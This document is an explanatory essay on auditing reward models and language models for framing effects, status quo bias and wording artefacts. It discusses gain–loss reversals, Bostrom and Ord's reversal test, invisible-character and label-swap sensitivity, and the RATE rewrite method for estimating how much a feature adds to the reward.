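No published study appears to run either of these reversals on a reward model. The closest is the experiment that also produced the finding about common words, in which Christian and colleagues tested ten open reward models. Each model scored every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary as an answer to three questions, which asked for the "greatest", the "best" and the "worst" thing ever. The models built on Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Gemma have about 256,000.

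They compared the reward models' scores with lists of words that experts had rated from negative to positive, in one case on a scale from −5 to 5. For each model, they measured how steeply the score rose or fell with the rating, separately for positive and negative words. A steep slope among positive words means that the model gives "good" and "wonderful" very different scores.

The slope was steeper among positive words than among negative ones in eight of the ten models with "greatest" and in nine with "best". With "worst", negative words scored higher. The slope was steeper among negative words on average, but in only five of the ten models individually.

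The "worst" results rule out the simplest form of the positive-word confound, in which a reward model always scores positive words higher, even for "worst". But a negative word is the right answer to that question, so the results are weak evidence about cases like the operation, where a positive and a negative word are equally correct. The weedkiller comparison is therefore still necessary.

Christian and colleagues liken the pattern to people's tendency to notice good features when choosing and bad ones when rejecting. It isn't strictly a framing effect, because "best" and "worst" ask for different answers, whereas the two versions of the disease problem describe the same outcomes. The experiment does show that reward models can be more sensitive to differences among good things under one wording and among bad things under another.

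It also shows that one wording can't replace the other, because the scores for "worst" aren't simply the reverse of the scores for "best". Many words scored badly on both questions, and a few scored well on both, including non-committal answers such as "depends".

When developers collect preference data, they ask raters to pick the better response, never the worse one. The researchers suspect that this may leave reward models better at grading good answers than bad ones. If so, an equally strong framing effect in raters could produce smaller margins between grim responses than between cheerful ones, and an auditor who tested only grim responses might underestimate the effect.

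### Forty-five models and a surgeon

There is much more evidence on language models that answer questions. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 of them for eight biases. The researchers worked with psychologists to write 220 templates, 30 of them for framing. They filled in each template 25 different ways and wrote each version at five levels of detail, which gave 3,750 framing prompts. Across all eight biases, they collected almost 2.9 million answers.

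The models' average rates of biased answers across the eight biases ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. The spread was much wider for framing alone, where the rate was 6% for o4-mini, 19% for GPT-4.1, 26% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 87% for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

One example compares two equally qualified surgeons, one with an 11% mortality rate and the other with an 83% success rate. The first surgeon is better, since 11% mortality means 89% success. Choosing the second counts as framing bias.

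This question isn't a gain–loss reversal because it has only one version, in which the worse surgeon gets the positive description. A model with the opposite bias, one that always chooses the surgeon described by mortality, would choose the first surgeon every time and score as unbiased. To catch it, the auditor would also need a second version, in which the better surgeon has an 89% success rate and the worse one a 17% mortality rate.

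The question also tests arithmetic. A model that doesn't subtract 11 from 100 may choose the 83% because it's the bigger number. This could be why Knipper and colleagues found that models trained to reason before answering did better on framing, without comparable gains on the other biases. A model that guessed between the two surgeons would give the "biased" answer half the time, so rates around 50% in very small models may reflect confusion more than the effect of the wording.

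Their test of prospect theory, the theory that losses weigh more than equal gains, has a related weakness. One example offers a choice between a sure 100 coins and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, so they count taking the sure 100 as bias. But caution alone would lead to the same choice, and they include no version with the gains and losses reversed to tell the two apart.

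### Seven models that seem to lean the other way

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) used a signed score to test seven newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, though their developers have since released stronger ones. The questions were five items for each of six biases, taken from the management scenarios of Malberg and colleagues. Each model answered each version ten times at every setting, for 12,350 calls in all.

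The framing items use attribute framing. A model reads a percentage worded positively, or the matching percentage worded negatively, and gives a rating on a seven-point scale. People give lower ratings to the negative wording. Kraishan scores the shift from −1 to 1, where positive numbers match the human direction. The average for framing was −0.336, a shift of about two points on the seven-point scale in the opposite direction from people's. All seven models had a negative average, and the result was statistically reliable even with only five items (95% interval −0.403 to −0.245).

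Loss aversion had an even larger average, −0.586, and was also negative in all seven models. But its interval ran from −0.914 to +0.031, so the results varied too much across the five items to be conclusive. These items don't reverse gains and losses either. Each offers a choice between a sure gain and an even chance of winning a multiple of that amount or losing that amount, and the two versions differ only in the order of the options.

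Kraishan suggests that the models may have learned to maximise the average payoff. However, Malberg and colleagues specify only that the multiple is greater than 2, and the gamble has the higher average only if the multiple exceeds 3. With a multiple of 2.5, the gamble averages 0.75 times the sure amount, so a model that maximised the average would take the sure gain and look loss-averse. If the five items had different multiples, that could be one reason why their results differ.

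When Malberg and colleagues ran their full set of framing items on 20 older models, the average was +0.41, in the human direction. The sign may differ for newer models because the models have changed, but the two papers also subtract in opposite orders. Malberg and colleagues take the rating for the positive wording minus the rating for the negative one, while Kraishan does the reverse. Both then multiply the difference by a direction setting of 1 or −1 that comes with each item.

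A model that behaves like a person might give the positive wording a 6 and the negative wording a 4. With the setting at 1 in both formulas, the older one gives (6 − 4) / 6 = +0.33 and the newer one gives (4 − 6) / 6 = −0.33. Kraishan reports using the setting "as specified" in the benchmark, so the reversal could be an artefact of the order of subtraction. The positive result for anchoring, the influence of an arbitrary number, doesn't rule this out, because the setting needn't be the same for every bias.

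The paper reports scores but not the underlying ratings, so it doesn't resolve the question. The data are public, and comparing the average rating for each wording would resolve it. Until someone does that, the size of the effect is better established than its direction. A shift of two points on a seven-point scale is large in either direction.

The two studies conflict less than their main results suggest. Knipper and colleagues tested far more models and items, but their score doesn't distinguish an unbiased model from one with a reversed bias. Kraishan's score does, but the study has only five framing items, and the sign of the effect is uncertain. If the reversal is real, both results could be true. Newer models would then avoid the human error on the surgeon question but still rate things differently depending on the wording.

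They disagree more clearly about reasoning. Kraishan compared reasoning models with matched versions that answered directly and found no reliable overall difference in the size of their biases. The disagreement may come from the tasks, since reasoning helps with the subtraction in the surgeon question, but rating a single percentage requires no subtraction.

### Testing both directions

An audit of a reward model should use both wordings of every item and keep the sign of the result. An audit that counts only human-like errors would miss a framing effect of −0.6, even though a reward model with that effect would give advice that depends on the wording as much as one with an effect of +0.6.

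Averaging can also hide framing effects. If half the items have an effect of +0.6 and half have −0.6, the average is zero, even though the wording matters in every item. The auditor should report the average size of the effects, ignoring their signs, alongside the signed average. The average size is never negative, and some framing effects vanish when the same item is reworded, so the auditor should also compare it with the effects of rewordings that don't change the frame.

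A reversed effect would also cast doubt on the claim that the reward model inherited its bias from raters. If raters have the bias that Tversky and Kahneman found, a reward model that copied it would favor the certain option for gains and the gamble for losses. Copying that bias alone couldn't produce the opposite pattern. Kraishan suggests that preference training may have made models overcorrect for a human bias, but offers this only as one interpretation of the data.

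The lean could still come from raters. Raters judge advice instead of making the choice themselves, and someone who would gamble to avoid 400 deaths might hesitate to approve of a response that tells somebody else to gamble. The preference data would then contain the reverse of the textbook framing effect, and the reward model would have inherited it. The auditor therefore has to check which way the preference data lean before concluding that the model inherited a framing effect of either sign.

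## How can the reversal test be applied to a reward model?

A label swap compares two options, but many questions people ask a chatbot concern a quantity, such as how many hours to work or how much to save. The reversal test checks judgments about both increasing and decreasing a quantity from its current level. It comes from a debate in bioethics about whether it would be good to raise human intelligence by safe medical means. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, pointed out that most people who think an increase in intelligence would make things worse would probably say the same of a decrease. Together, those two judgments imply that the present level is a local optimum, where a small change in either direction does harm.

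In the reversal test, someone who thinks that changing a quantity would have bad overall consequences considers changing it in the opposite direction. If that also seems bad, they have to explain why no change to the quantity could improve matters. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

The argument for the rule is that local optima are rare. A curve of how well things go at each value of the quantity usually has only a few peaks, and at almost every other point a small step in the right direction is an improvement. Unless something put the present value on a peak, finding it there would be a coincidence, so whoever claims it is there has the burden of proof.

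Bostrom and Ord's best example is a report by the US President's Council on Bioethics. The Council worried at length about extending human life, but said it wouldn't favour shortening it either and denied that the present lifespan was ideal. Bostrom and Ord reply that the Council owes its readers an argument. The philosopher Michael Sandel's view may pass the test, because he objects to parents choosing their children's genes but also seems to think that parents already have too much influence over their children.

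### When staying put is justified

Failing to find a better value isn't always a bias, and Bostrom and Ord discuss four ways to meet the challenge.

Evolutionary adaptation is one reason to think a trait is already near its best value. The ratio of heart size to body size probably is, because natural selection would have removed worse ratios. The same argument is weak for intelligence. Modern life makes different demands, and the food needed to run a larger brain is no longer scarce. Evolution also may never have produced a better design, and it selects for reproduction rather than happiness.

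Another reply to the reversal test appeals to transition costs. Few people doubt that metric units are better than American ones, but switching might cost more than it would gain. Risk can also be a reason to keep the status quo, but only if the expected losses from a change are larger than the expected gains, because uncertainty includes good surprises as well as bad ones. The last reply appeals to person-affecting ethics, the view that we should benefit people who will exist anyway. On that view, we may have no reason to create cleverer people, or to change someone so much that they become a different person. Bostrom and Ord answer that children change enormously as they grow up, and nobody thinks this is bad for them.

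They don't think these replies justify opposing cognitive enhancement, but they accept that keeping the status quo is sometimes right. If everyone became four inches taller, for example, clothes, buildings and vehicles would no longer fit, with no obvious benefit to make up for it. They also give a case in which the present value is almost by definition a local optimum for equality. If a person has exactly the average level of welfare, raising or lowering it makes society less equal.

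### Scoring a range of values

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a reversal test of a reward model, or of a language model that answers questions, so the following probe is a proposal.

An auditor can apply the test to the length of the working week, for example. In the prompt, full-time staff at a company work 40 hours a week, the company could change this at no cost, and yearly pay would stay the same. The question is how long the week should be. The responses all read "The working week should be 36 hours" and differ only in the number. The auditor scores responses across the whole range of hours and finds the one with the highest score, then changes the current hours in the prompt and scores the same responses again. Scoring many responses takes little compute, and Christian and colleagues have scored entire vocabularies.

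These scores, for two imaginary reward models, are invented:

| Reward model | Stated present | 32 hours | 36 hours | 40 hours | 44 hours | 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40 | 1.0 | 1.7 | **2.6** | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| X | 36 | 1.4 | **2.9** | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Y | 40 | 0.6 | 1.4 | **2.3** | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Y | 36 | 1.6 | 2.4 | **3.3** | 2.2 | 1.5 |

When the stated present is 40, both models score a shorter week and a longer week below the present one. Under Bostrom and Ord's reversal test, a person who judged this way would need to explain why the present week is better than both alternatives. Those two rows do not distinguish X from Y.

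Changing which workweek the prompt describes as current reveals a difference between X and Y. X's peak moves to 36 hours, so X has a label-driven anchor. Y's peak stays at 40. All of Y's scores rise by 1.0, but that could be the constant that differs from prompt to prompt. Y may have a content-driven anchor, perhaps because 40-hour weeks are common in its training text, or 40 hours may really be best, and this probe can't distinguish between the two explanations.

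The default-swap calculation still works for any two values in the range. For X, the margin of 40 over 36 is 0.9 when 40 is the present value and −0.7 when 36 is, so the default effect is (0.9 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.8. For Y, both margins are 0.9, so the default effect is zero. An auditor should calculate the default effect as well as note where the peaks are, because a label effect may not show up in the peaks, just as it may not show up in a count of flips.

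The nearest precedent is the budget experiment in which Horton and colleagues presented each of four splits in turn as the current one. With GPT-4, a split's score fell by 0.040 for each percentage point it was from the current split. A split 20 points away therefore lost 0.8, which cuts its odds of being chosen by more than half. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the score fell by 0.020 per point.

That suggests scores form a hill around the present value, whereas X's scores have a spike there. When the present value moves from 40 to 36, X's scores for 32, 44 and 48 hours all rise by the same 0.4, so the label helps only the exact value that carries it. A spike would teach the policy to recommend no change, while a hill would teach it to recommend small changes. Four splits were too few to tell the two apart clearly, but a sweep in one-hour steps should do better.

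Small steps also help rule out merit as the explanation. A smooth curve is almost flat near its peak, so even if 40 hours is ideal, 39.5 can't be much worse. If 40 still beats both 39.5 and 40.5 by 0.8, it is hard to see how merit could explain the gap. A preference for round numbers could, but it wouldn't move to 36 when the label does.

### A reward model that always wants a change

Suppose a reward model's score peaks at 36 hours when 40 is labeled as the company's current hours, and at 32 when 36 is. The model passes the reversal test both times, because it scores a change in one direction as an improvement. But its advice still depends on the label, because it always recommends four hours less than the current number.

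A reward model could plausibly lean toward change, since the models in Malberg and colleagues' management scenarios tended to prefer it. *Progress bias versus status quo bias* (Hofmann, 2020) uses "progress bias" for the various sources of unwarranted optimism about science and technology, and argues that they may be as strong as status quo bias. The same concern applies to the working week, even though it isn't a technology. An auditor who changes the stated status quo only after finding that the reward peaks there will miss a lean toward change.

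Swapping which option is the status quo resembles a piece of everyday advice that EA Forum's *Reversal test* distinguishes from Bostrom and Ord's rule. Someone who is unsure about moving to another city can imagine already living there and ask whether they would move back. People find it hard to imagine this without being influenced by where they actually live. An auditor can make the same swap for a reward model just by editing the prompt.

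### Does the reward model use the number?

Editing the prompt achieves nothing if the reward model ignores the edit. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) gives some reason to worry that this happens. It compares three ways of altering the question given to reward models that grade solutions to mathematics problems: removing it, replacing it with another question, and replacing its numbers with random ones. Removing the question changed the scores less than either replacement did.

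If a reward model can score responses without using the question, Y's fixed peak may mean only that Y ignored the present week stated in the prompt. The auditor can check this with two extra responses, "A 36-hour week would be shorter than your present one" and "A 36-hour week would be the same as your present one." Which response is better depends on the stated present week. If Y scores them the same way whichever week the prompt states, its fixed peak is not evidence for or against status quo bias.

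The sensitivity to mismatched numbers creates the opposite problem. A reward model may have learned to favour responses whose numbers match those in the prompt, which is useful when grading arithmetic. "36 hours" would then score higher whenever the prompt contained "36", and X would appear to have a label-driven anchor when it was only matching numbers. An auditor can avoid this by putting both numbers in both prompts and swapping their roles. In one version, the company works 40 hours and a similar company in another town works 36. In the other, the company works 36 and the similar one works 40. Any bonus for matching a number then applies equally to both values and cancels out.

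### How many peaks at the present are too many?

A single peak at the present value is weak evidence of status quo bias, since 40 hours might be the right answer. An auditor would therefore repeat the sweep for, say, 60 quantities, including speed limits, library loan periods and school starting ages. Bostrom and Ord suspect that status quo bias may be weaker in economic policy than in questions about human nature, so the list shouldn't consist only of economic quantities such as pensions and pay.

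How many of the 60 peaks should fall at the present value if the reward model has no bias? It depends on assumptions that nobody can check:

| Assumption | Expected peaks at the present value |
|---|---|
| Scores are pure noise, three values per quantity | 20 of 60 |
| Scores are pure noise, five values per quantity | 12 of 60 |
| Smooth curve, best value equally likely anywhere in a 40-hour range, steps of 8 hours | 12 of 60 |
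| Same curve, steps of 2 hours | 3 of 60 |

The last two rows treat every quantity as hours and assume a symmetrical curve, so the present value wins only if the best one lies within half a step of it. They illustrate Bostrom and Ord's caution, in a footnote, that large changes make the test less conclusive because a wide interval is more likely to contain a local optimum. A 10-hour week and a 70-hour week are both worse than a 40-hour week for most companies, so a reward model that scores them that way isn't suspicious.

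Very small steps, however, make the results more sensitive to noise. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) proves that a reward model can rank every better response above every worse one and still give different scores to equally good responses. In its simplest case, noise moves each score up or down by at most half the gap between one quality level and the next. Two equally good responses then differ by more than a tenth of that gap 81% of the time, and by more than half of it 25% of the time. Some value will therefore always score highest, even if all are equally good. Repeating the sweep doesn't help, because the noise is fixed for each prompt and response, so the auditor has to vary the wording and average the results.

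Engineers, regulators and negotiators have also spent years adjusting some of these quantities, so an unbiased reward model might well put the peak for a common medicine at its present dose. This could push the expected number of peaks at the present value well above 20. Finding 15 of the 60 peaks there would be unremarkable, while 45 would look suspicious unless the list was full of well-tuned quantities. The interpretation of a count between 15 and 45 depends heavily on the list, which is a good reason to settle the list before scoring anything.

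Changing which value the prompt calls present partly solves this problem. Suppose the real-world value scores highest for 45 quantities when the prompt calls it present, but for only 25 when the prompt calls a neighbouring value present. We can attribute the difference of 20 to the label without assuming how often the present value is optimal. For the other 25, the content may anchor the model to the real-world value, or that value may really be optimal, and we still have no exact baseline for these cases.

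### Building a double reversal

In Bostrom and Ord's second test, a chemical that causes mild brain damage gets into the water supply, and nobody can remove it. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to offset the damage, so surely people should take it. Years later, the chemical is about to disappear, and if nobody does anything, everyone will become cleverer than they were before the contamination. Poisoning the water to prevent this seems absurd. Leaving the water alone has the same result as using the therapy in a world where the water was never poisoned, so using it there should be good too.

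The general form of the test is for someone who thinks that raising and lowering a quantity would both be bad. They first imagine that an outside factor is about to move the quantity, and consider whether it would be good to intervene to keep it where it is. If so, they imagine that the factor is about to vanish, and consider whether it would be good to undo the intervention. If undoing it would not be good, there is a strong initial case for making the intervention even without the outside factor.

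The test sets two ideas of the status quo against each other, the current value of the quantity and whatever happens if nobody acts. In pension terms, the second is the default.

For the working week, a piece of free scheduling software can play the part of the gene therapy, and a paperwork rule can play the part of the poison. The software saves each employee four hours a week, and the rule costs each of them four. Staff work 40 hours at the start of every situation:

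| Situation | If the company does nothing | If it acts | Choice if attached to the current number | Choice if attached to inaction | Bostrom and Ord's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, software available | 40 | 36 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Rule about to begin, software available | 44 | 40 | 40 | 44 | 40 |
| Rule about to end, software installed | 36 | 40 | 40 | 36 | 36 |

The responses name a number of hours, as in the sweep. In the last situation, "acting" means removing the software, the equivalent of poisoning the water. A reward model that chooses 40 every time therefore favors discarding a useful program to keep the company's staff working longer. This may reflect a bias toward that number, or 40 hours may really be best. Bostrom and Ord accept the same pattern for height, where it could make sense to prevent a fall and later to prevent a rise.

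A reward model that shows Bostrom and Ord's pattern is inconsistent. With no rule in force, the choice is between 40 hours without the software and 36 hours with it. The choice is the same after the rule ends, but the reward model scores the other option higher.

Bostrom and Ord would conclude that 36 hours is probably better. Checking that conclusion requires the reward model's scores as well as its choices. Suppose the margin of 36 over 40 is −0.9 when there is no rule and 0.5 when the rule is about to end. Half the difference between the margins is 0.7, which measures the pull toward inaction, and half their sum is −0.2, which is a slight preference for 40. The reward model chose 36 when the rule was about to end only because doing nothing led there, so the conclusion doesn't follow. If the margins were −0.3 and 1.1, the pull toward inaction would be the same, but half the sum would be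 0.4 in favour of 36, and Bostrom and Ord would be right. The poisoned-water story has the same weakness when the test is applied to people, since some of their reluctance to poison the water could be omission bias.

Christian Weidemann, in *Towards a Heuristic for Nanoethics* (2009), objects that the double test can hide transition costs, even though the question may be whether the benefits outweigh those costs. This applies to the working week. If the software were expensive, it could make sense both to refuse to buy it and to keep it once installed. So the software has to be free, and the prompt has to say that installing and removing it take no effort. The double test has had little use. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, could find no philosopher who had applied it in print.

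### Which objections reach the probe?

Clarke mainly criticizes the simple test. He argues that Bostrom and Ord need to modify their description of it and clarify the burden of proof, that they overlooked a way of meeting that burden, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they believed. The last two points affect the sweep. If there are more good reasons for staying put than Bostrom and Ord's four, more of the peaks at the present value could be justified, and the auditor has to choose quantities more carefully. These points do much less to weaken the finding that a peak follows the label, because a reason why 40 hours is best doesn't explain why 36 becomes best when the prompt calls it present.

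Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, is more hostile. He accuses Bostrom and Ord of offering a false choice, in which people must either believe that human nature is already optimal or endorse enhancement. He also thinks that they reverse the burden of proof, since people who want action on global warming have to produce evidence, whereas here the people who decline to prepare for a speculative future have to justify themselves. He compares this to creationists demanding absolute proof of evolution. (Clarke thinks the comparison fails, because creationists want equal treatment for their theory and don't try to place a burden on biologists.)

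Neither complaint is a serious problem for the probe. The auditor isn't asking anyone to endorse a 36-hour week, and moving the label can produce evidence of bias instead of just demanding a defence. But if the peak doesn't move with the label, the auditor must again rely on the burden of proof, and Nordmann's complaint has some force.

His deeper objection, that a human being is not a collection of parameters that someone could optimise one at a time, does apply to the probe. Working hours aren't independent of other quantities either. A shorter week raises hourly pay if yearly pay is fixed, and cuts income if hourly pay is fixed. Schools, shifts and suppliers may all have adapted to 40 hours, which would make 40 a real local optimum as long as everything else stayed the same. Changing one number in the prompt also leaves it unclear whether the rest of the company has adapted to 36. The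 prompt therefore has to specify what else changes and what doesn't, and some quantities are too dependent on others to be worth including.

### Who has to give the reason?

When a person fails the reversal test, someone can ask them why the present value should be the best one. A reward model outputs only a number, with no explanation. Asking a chatbot to defend the score wouldn't help much, because it could write a plausible case for 40 hours without any information about why the reward model scored 40 highest.

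The developer should have to justify those scores, having chosen to train a policy on them. It could ask people who study working hours whether 40 is better than 38 and 42, and why. A good reason should also lead to a testable prediction. If the reason is that 40 hours fits the opening times of local nurseries, the peak in the scores should move when the prompt says that the nurseries have changed their hours. If it doesn't move, the nurseries' hours may still be a good reason to keep a 40-hour week, but they aren't what produced the score.

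Caviola, Mannino and colleagues (2014), in *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement*, suggest testing whether people change their minds about enhancement after applying the reversal test. If they do, that is a reason to think bias influenced their earlier view. A developer could try this with the raters who compare responses, by asking half of them to consider the opposite change before they choose. If those raters were less likely to favor 40 hours than the rest, some of the reward model's preference for 40 could have come from raters who hadn't considered the opposite change.

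## How can a swap effect be told apart from accidents of wording?

A counterfactual swap should change only one feature of a text, but it usually changes several. Turning "I'd gain £200 a year by switching" into "I'm losing £200 a year by staying" changes the frame, but also the tense, the mood and the last word. A response that recommends switching then repeats a word from the first prompt but not the second. If the margin moves by 0.4, the auditor can't tell which of these changes moved it. As with the reversal test, scoring the same texts again doesn't help.

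### Four invisible characters

*Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024) shows that a single pair can be badly misleading. In a 2026 revision of the paper, four open-weight language models choose between flight A, which costs $200 and takes five hours, and flight B, which costs $350 and takes two. Each model answers with one letter, and Mohammadi reads the probability of each letter directly.

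One of the models, Meta's Muse Glimmer, chose the cheaper flight with probability 0.438. Changing "costs $200" to "costs only $200" in the prompt raised the probability to 0.531 and changed the more likely answer. Inserting four invisible characters after the question also raised the probability from 0.438 to 0.531, so the increase with "only" may not be a framing effect.

To test whether the word "only" caused the effect, Mohammadi listed ten edits that leave the choice the same, such as replacing "Flight" with "Option" or a comma with a semicolon. Applying or omitting each edit gives 2^10 = 1,024 wordings of the question. Adding "only" made the cheaper flight more likely in 347 of them, less likely in 429, and made no difference in 248. The average effect was −0.01 on the log-odds scale, the same scale as a reward model's margins. If the original question had said "is priced at" instead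 of "costs", adding "only" would have had no effect. In the two Gemma models, "only" made the cheaper flight less likely in nearly every wording.

The edits also interact. Mohammadi divides the credit for a change in the answer among them using the Shapley value, a game theory rule for dividing a joint result among its contributors. An edit's Shapley value is the change in log-odds when it is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the edits. For example, putting both flights on one line moved the log-odds of Muse Glimmer's answer by +0.38 when it was the only edit and by −0.38 when it was added after all the others. Its Shapley value was −0.08. A value near zero can therefore mean that an edit has no effect, or that it has opposite effects depending on which other edits are present, so Mohammadi also reports each edit's effect when it is made alone and when it is added last.

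For comparison, Mohammadi included one substantive edit, a $150 change in the price of flight A. In Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8 27B, the ten cosmetic edits together received more credit than the price change on half of the 16 versions of the flight question. In the Gemma models, the price change received more credit than the cosmetic edits on three quarters of the versions.

The models did take the flights into account. On the ten versions where one flight was better in some respect and worse in none, every model chose it with a probability above 0.9. Huang found that wording matters most when the options are nearly equal, and auditors of default effects tend to pick such items.

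These are language models answering questions, and reward models may be less sensitive to wording. An auditor can check by treating the swap of the word "current" as one more edit alongside the cosmetic ones. Ten cosmetic edits and the label swap, each either made or not, give 2,048 prompts. Scoring two responses under each prompt produces 4,096 scores, which takes little compute.

### From "Case 1" to "(A)"

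Wording can also make a model appear to have a preference it doesn't have. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, reran an experiment by Takemoto in which a language model chooses who dies when a self-driving car's brakes fail. The model reads two outcomes, labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2", and picks one. From 50,000 such choices, Takemoto had estimated how much age, species, the number of people and other factors affected each model's decisions.

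Oh and Demberg first got nearly identical results for Llama 2 7B. When they renamed the options "(A)" and "(B)", almost every preference reversed, and the model nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer. But a model that always chooses the second option should show no preferences, so they looked at how Takemoto's program had built the scenarios.

The program had not balanced the two positions. For instance, the option that saved more people was in one position three times as often as in the other. The imbalance was worse for action and inaction, because the same one came first in all 24,805 scenarios that varied them. A model that always picked the same position would have appeared to have a perfect omission bias or a perfect action bias.

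Oh and Demberg rebalanced the scenarios and tried 16 formats of the same question, which varied the labels, the order, the punctuation and the instructions. They also ran a control in which one option kills people and the other spares them:

| Model | Answers that changed with "(A)" and "(B)" | Same answer in all 16 formats | Correct on the clear-cut control, "Case" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 0% | 90% |
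| Mistral 7B | 38% | 0.01% | 88% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 1.3% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20% | 12.6% | 99% |

They conclude that the models understand the task but can't reason about moral dilemmas. The control rules out simple confusion, at least in the larger models. But as with the default swap, flips reveal little about the size of an effect, and a model with real but weak preferences would also flip on close cases and get the clear ones right. The models also sampled their answers with some randomness, so some answers would have changed even if the researchers had asked the identical question twice. All of these models are old now, but the flaw in the scenarios would have misled an auditor of any model. Putting each option in each position, under each label, equally often would fix it.

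### Rewriting a response twice

An auditor who wants to test real responses as well as templates needs another way to change one feature at a time. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rewrite responses, then corrects for the model's mistakes to estimate how much a feature, such as positive sentiment, adds to the reward.

The naive estimate is the average reward of responses that have the feature minus the average reward of those that don't. If negative reviews also contain more typos, this estimate mixes the effect of negativity with the effect of typos.

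A single-rewrite estimate compares each response with its own rewrite. The researchers tell GPT-4o to make a positive review negative and change nothing else. Both versions have the same topic and author, so neither can explain a difference in their scores. But GPT-4o also tidies the writing, so the rewrite differs from the original in tidiness as well as sentiment.

RATE has the model rewrite the rewrite back again, and throws the original away. Write R for the reward, y for the response, and Re(y, 1) or Re(y, 0) for a rewrite that gives y the feature or removes it. The effect for one response is then:

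if y has the feature: R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

if y lacks it: R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

Each line compares two texts that the rewriter has tidied. Averaging over all the responses gives the overall effect.

One example in the RATE paper tests whether a film review starts with a vowel, a feature that shouldn't matter. The researchers added typos to 30% of the words, but only in reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o's rewrite, which started with a consonant and had no typos, scored −5.6, and so did the rewrite of that rewrite, which started with a vowel again. The single-rewrite estimate is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, a large penalty for starting with a vowel. RATE compares the two rewrites instead, so its estimate is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

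Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right answer on average, with an error inversely proportional to the square root of the number of responses, under two main assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. The second is that the reward is the sum of two parts, one that depends on the feature and whatever the rewriter never alters, and one that depends on the accidental changes. For example, a typo that lowers the reward by 0.5 in a positive review must also lower it by 0.5 in a negative one. The accidental changes then add the same average amount to both terms of the subtraction and cancel out.

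The experiments support RATE in cases where the true effect is known. As the researchers added more typos to the vowel reviews, the naive and single-rewrite estimates drifted further below zero, while RATE's estimate stayed close to it. They also used a sentiment classifier as a stand-in reward model, since a review's length shouldn't affect its sentiment score, and selected reviews so that the positive ones were increasingly likely to be long. The naive estimate changed with the selection, the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly, and RATE's estimate stayed the same.

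On real reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the "length bias" of reward models may be mostly a product of naive measurement. They also tested a model that had been trained to remove several of another model's biases, including length bias. By RATE's estimate, it had improved less than the naive comparison implied. Rewriting 25,000 reviews costs roughly $60.

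### Do the errors depend on direction?

For a framing audit, the feature would be "describes the outcome as a gain". RATE would require GPT-4o to make the same accidental changes when turning losses into gains as when turning gains into losses, and there are reasons to doubt that it would.

The rewrites that Reber and colleagues print contain some accidents of wording. When GPT-4o was asked to make neutral questions about folding clothes negative, it wrote "annoyingly the same size" and "frustratingly square". In another case, the rewriter made a list of what a criminal justice degree enables people to do negative by changing "able" to "unable". The reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then returned to 0.109 when the rewriter changed the word back. RATE would count the difference of 0.070 between the two rewrites as the effect of sentiment, but the negative version is also wrong. Reber and colleagues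 check for features that don't fit the text and avoid datasets where such mismatches are common.

Other studies also find lopsided errors, but in different directions. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that language models editing essays increased positive language by 37–54% and negative language by 24–38%, and tended to recast critical arguments as optimistic ones. In *CLEAR* (2025), Llama 3.1 made 335 argumentative texts more negative in tone and 211 more positive, with an overall drift toward neutral. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that summaries of Amazon reviews mostly shifted from positive to neutral, while summaries of news interviews shifted between neutral and negative in both directions.

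A steady drift cancels out in RATE if it is equally strong in both directions. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) has more direct evidence that the two directions differ, from published pairs of reviews in which an edit had reversed the sentiment. Language models classified 78–90% of the reviews correctly when the edit was toward positive, and 94–98% otherwise. Their explanations for the errors often pointed to leftover negativity or sarcasm, so edits toward positive seem to keep more of the original tone.

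None of this work tests gain–loss rewrites, which are a further difficulty because they have to change the number as well as the verb. If 600 people are at risk, the equivalent of "200 people will be saved" is "400 people will die". *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) notes that a language model asked to reverse a text often just adds "not", which would produce "200 people will not be saved" instead.

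When the errors depend on the direction of the rewrite, RATE can't detect them. Suppose the frame has no effect, but rewriting into loss wording adds a clumsy phrase that lowers the reward by 0.3. RATE rewrites a gain-framed response into a clumsy loss and then into a clean gain, so the gain frame appears to raise the reward by 0.3. It rewrites a loss-framed response into a clean gain and then into a clumsy loss, which gives the same result. Because the two halves of the estimate agree, comparing them doesn't reveal the error, and further rounds of rewriting would give the same answer.

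It's therefore safer to write the two frames by hand from a template and check the arithmetic. Putting the frame in the prompt also helps, because a penalty for clumsy wording that falls equally on both responses cancels out of the margin. RATE is still useful for auditing thousands of real responses, as long as someone reads a sample of rewrites in each direction and compares their length, fluency and accuracy.

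### From one pair to a test

Results vary even across well-made pairs, so the auditor needs to know whether the average differs from zero by more than chance would explain. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides most of the statistical methods for this. It tests whether harmless changes to a prompt or response lower reward models' confidence in the right answer.

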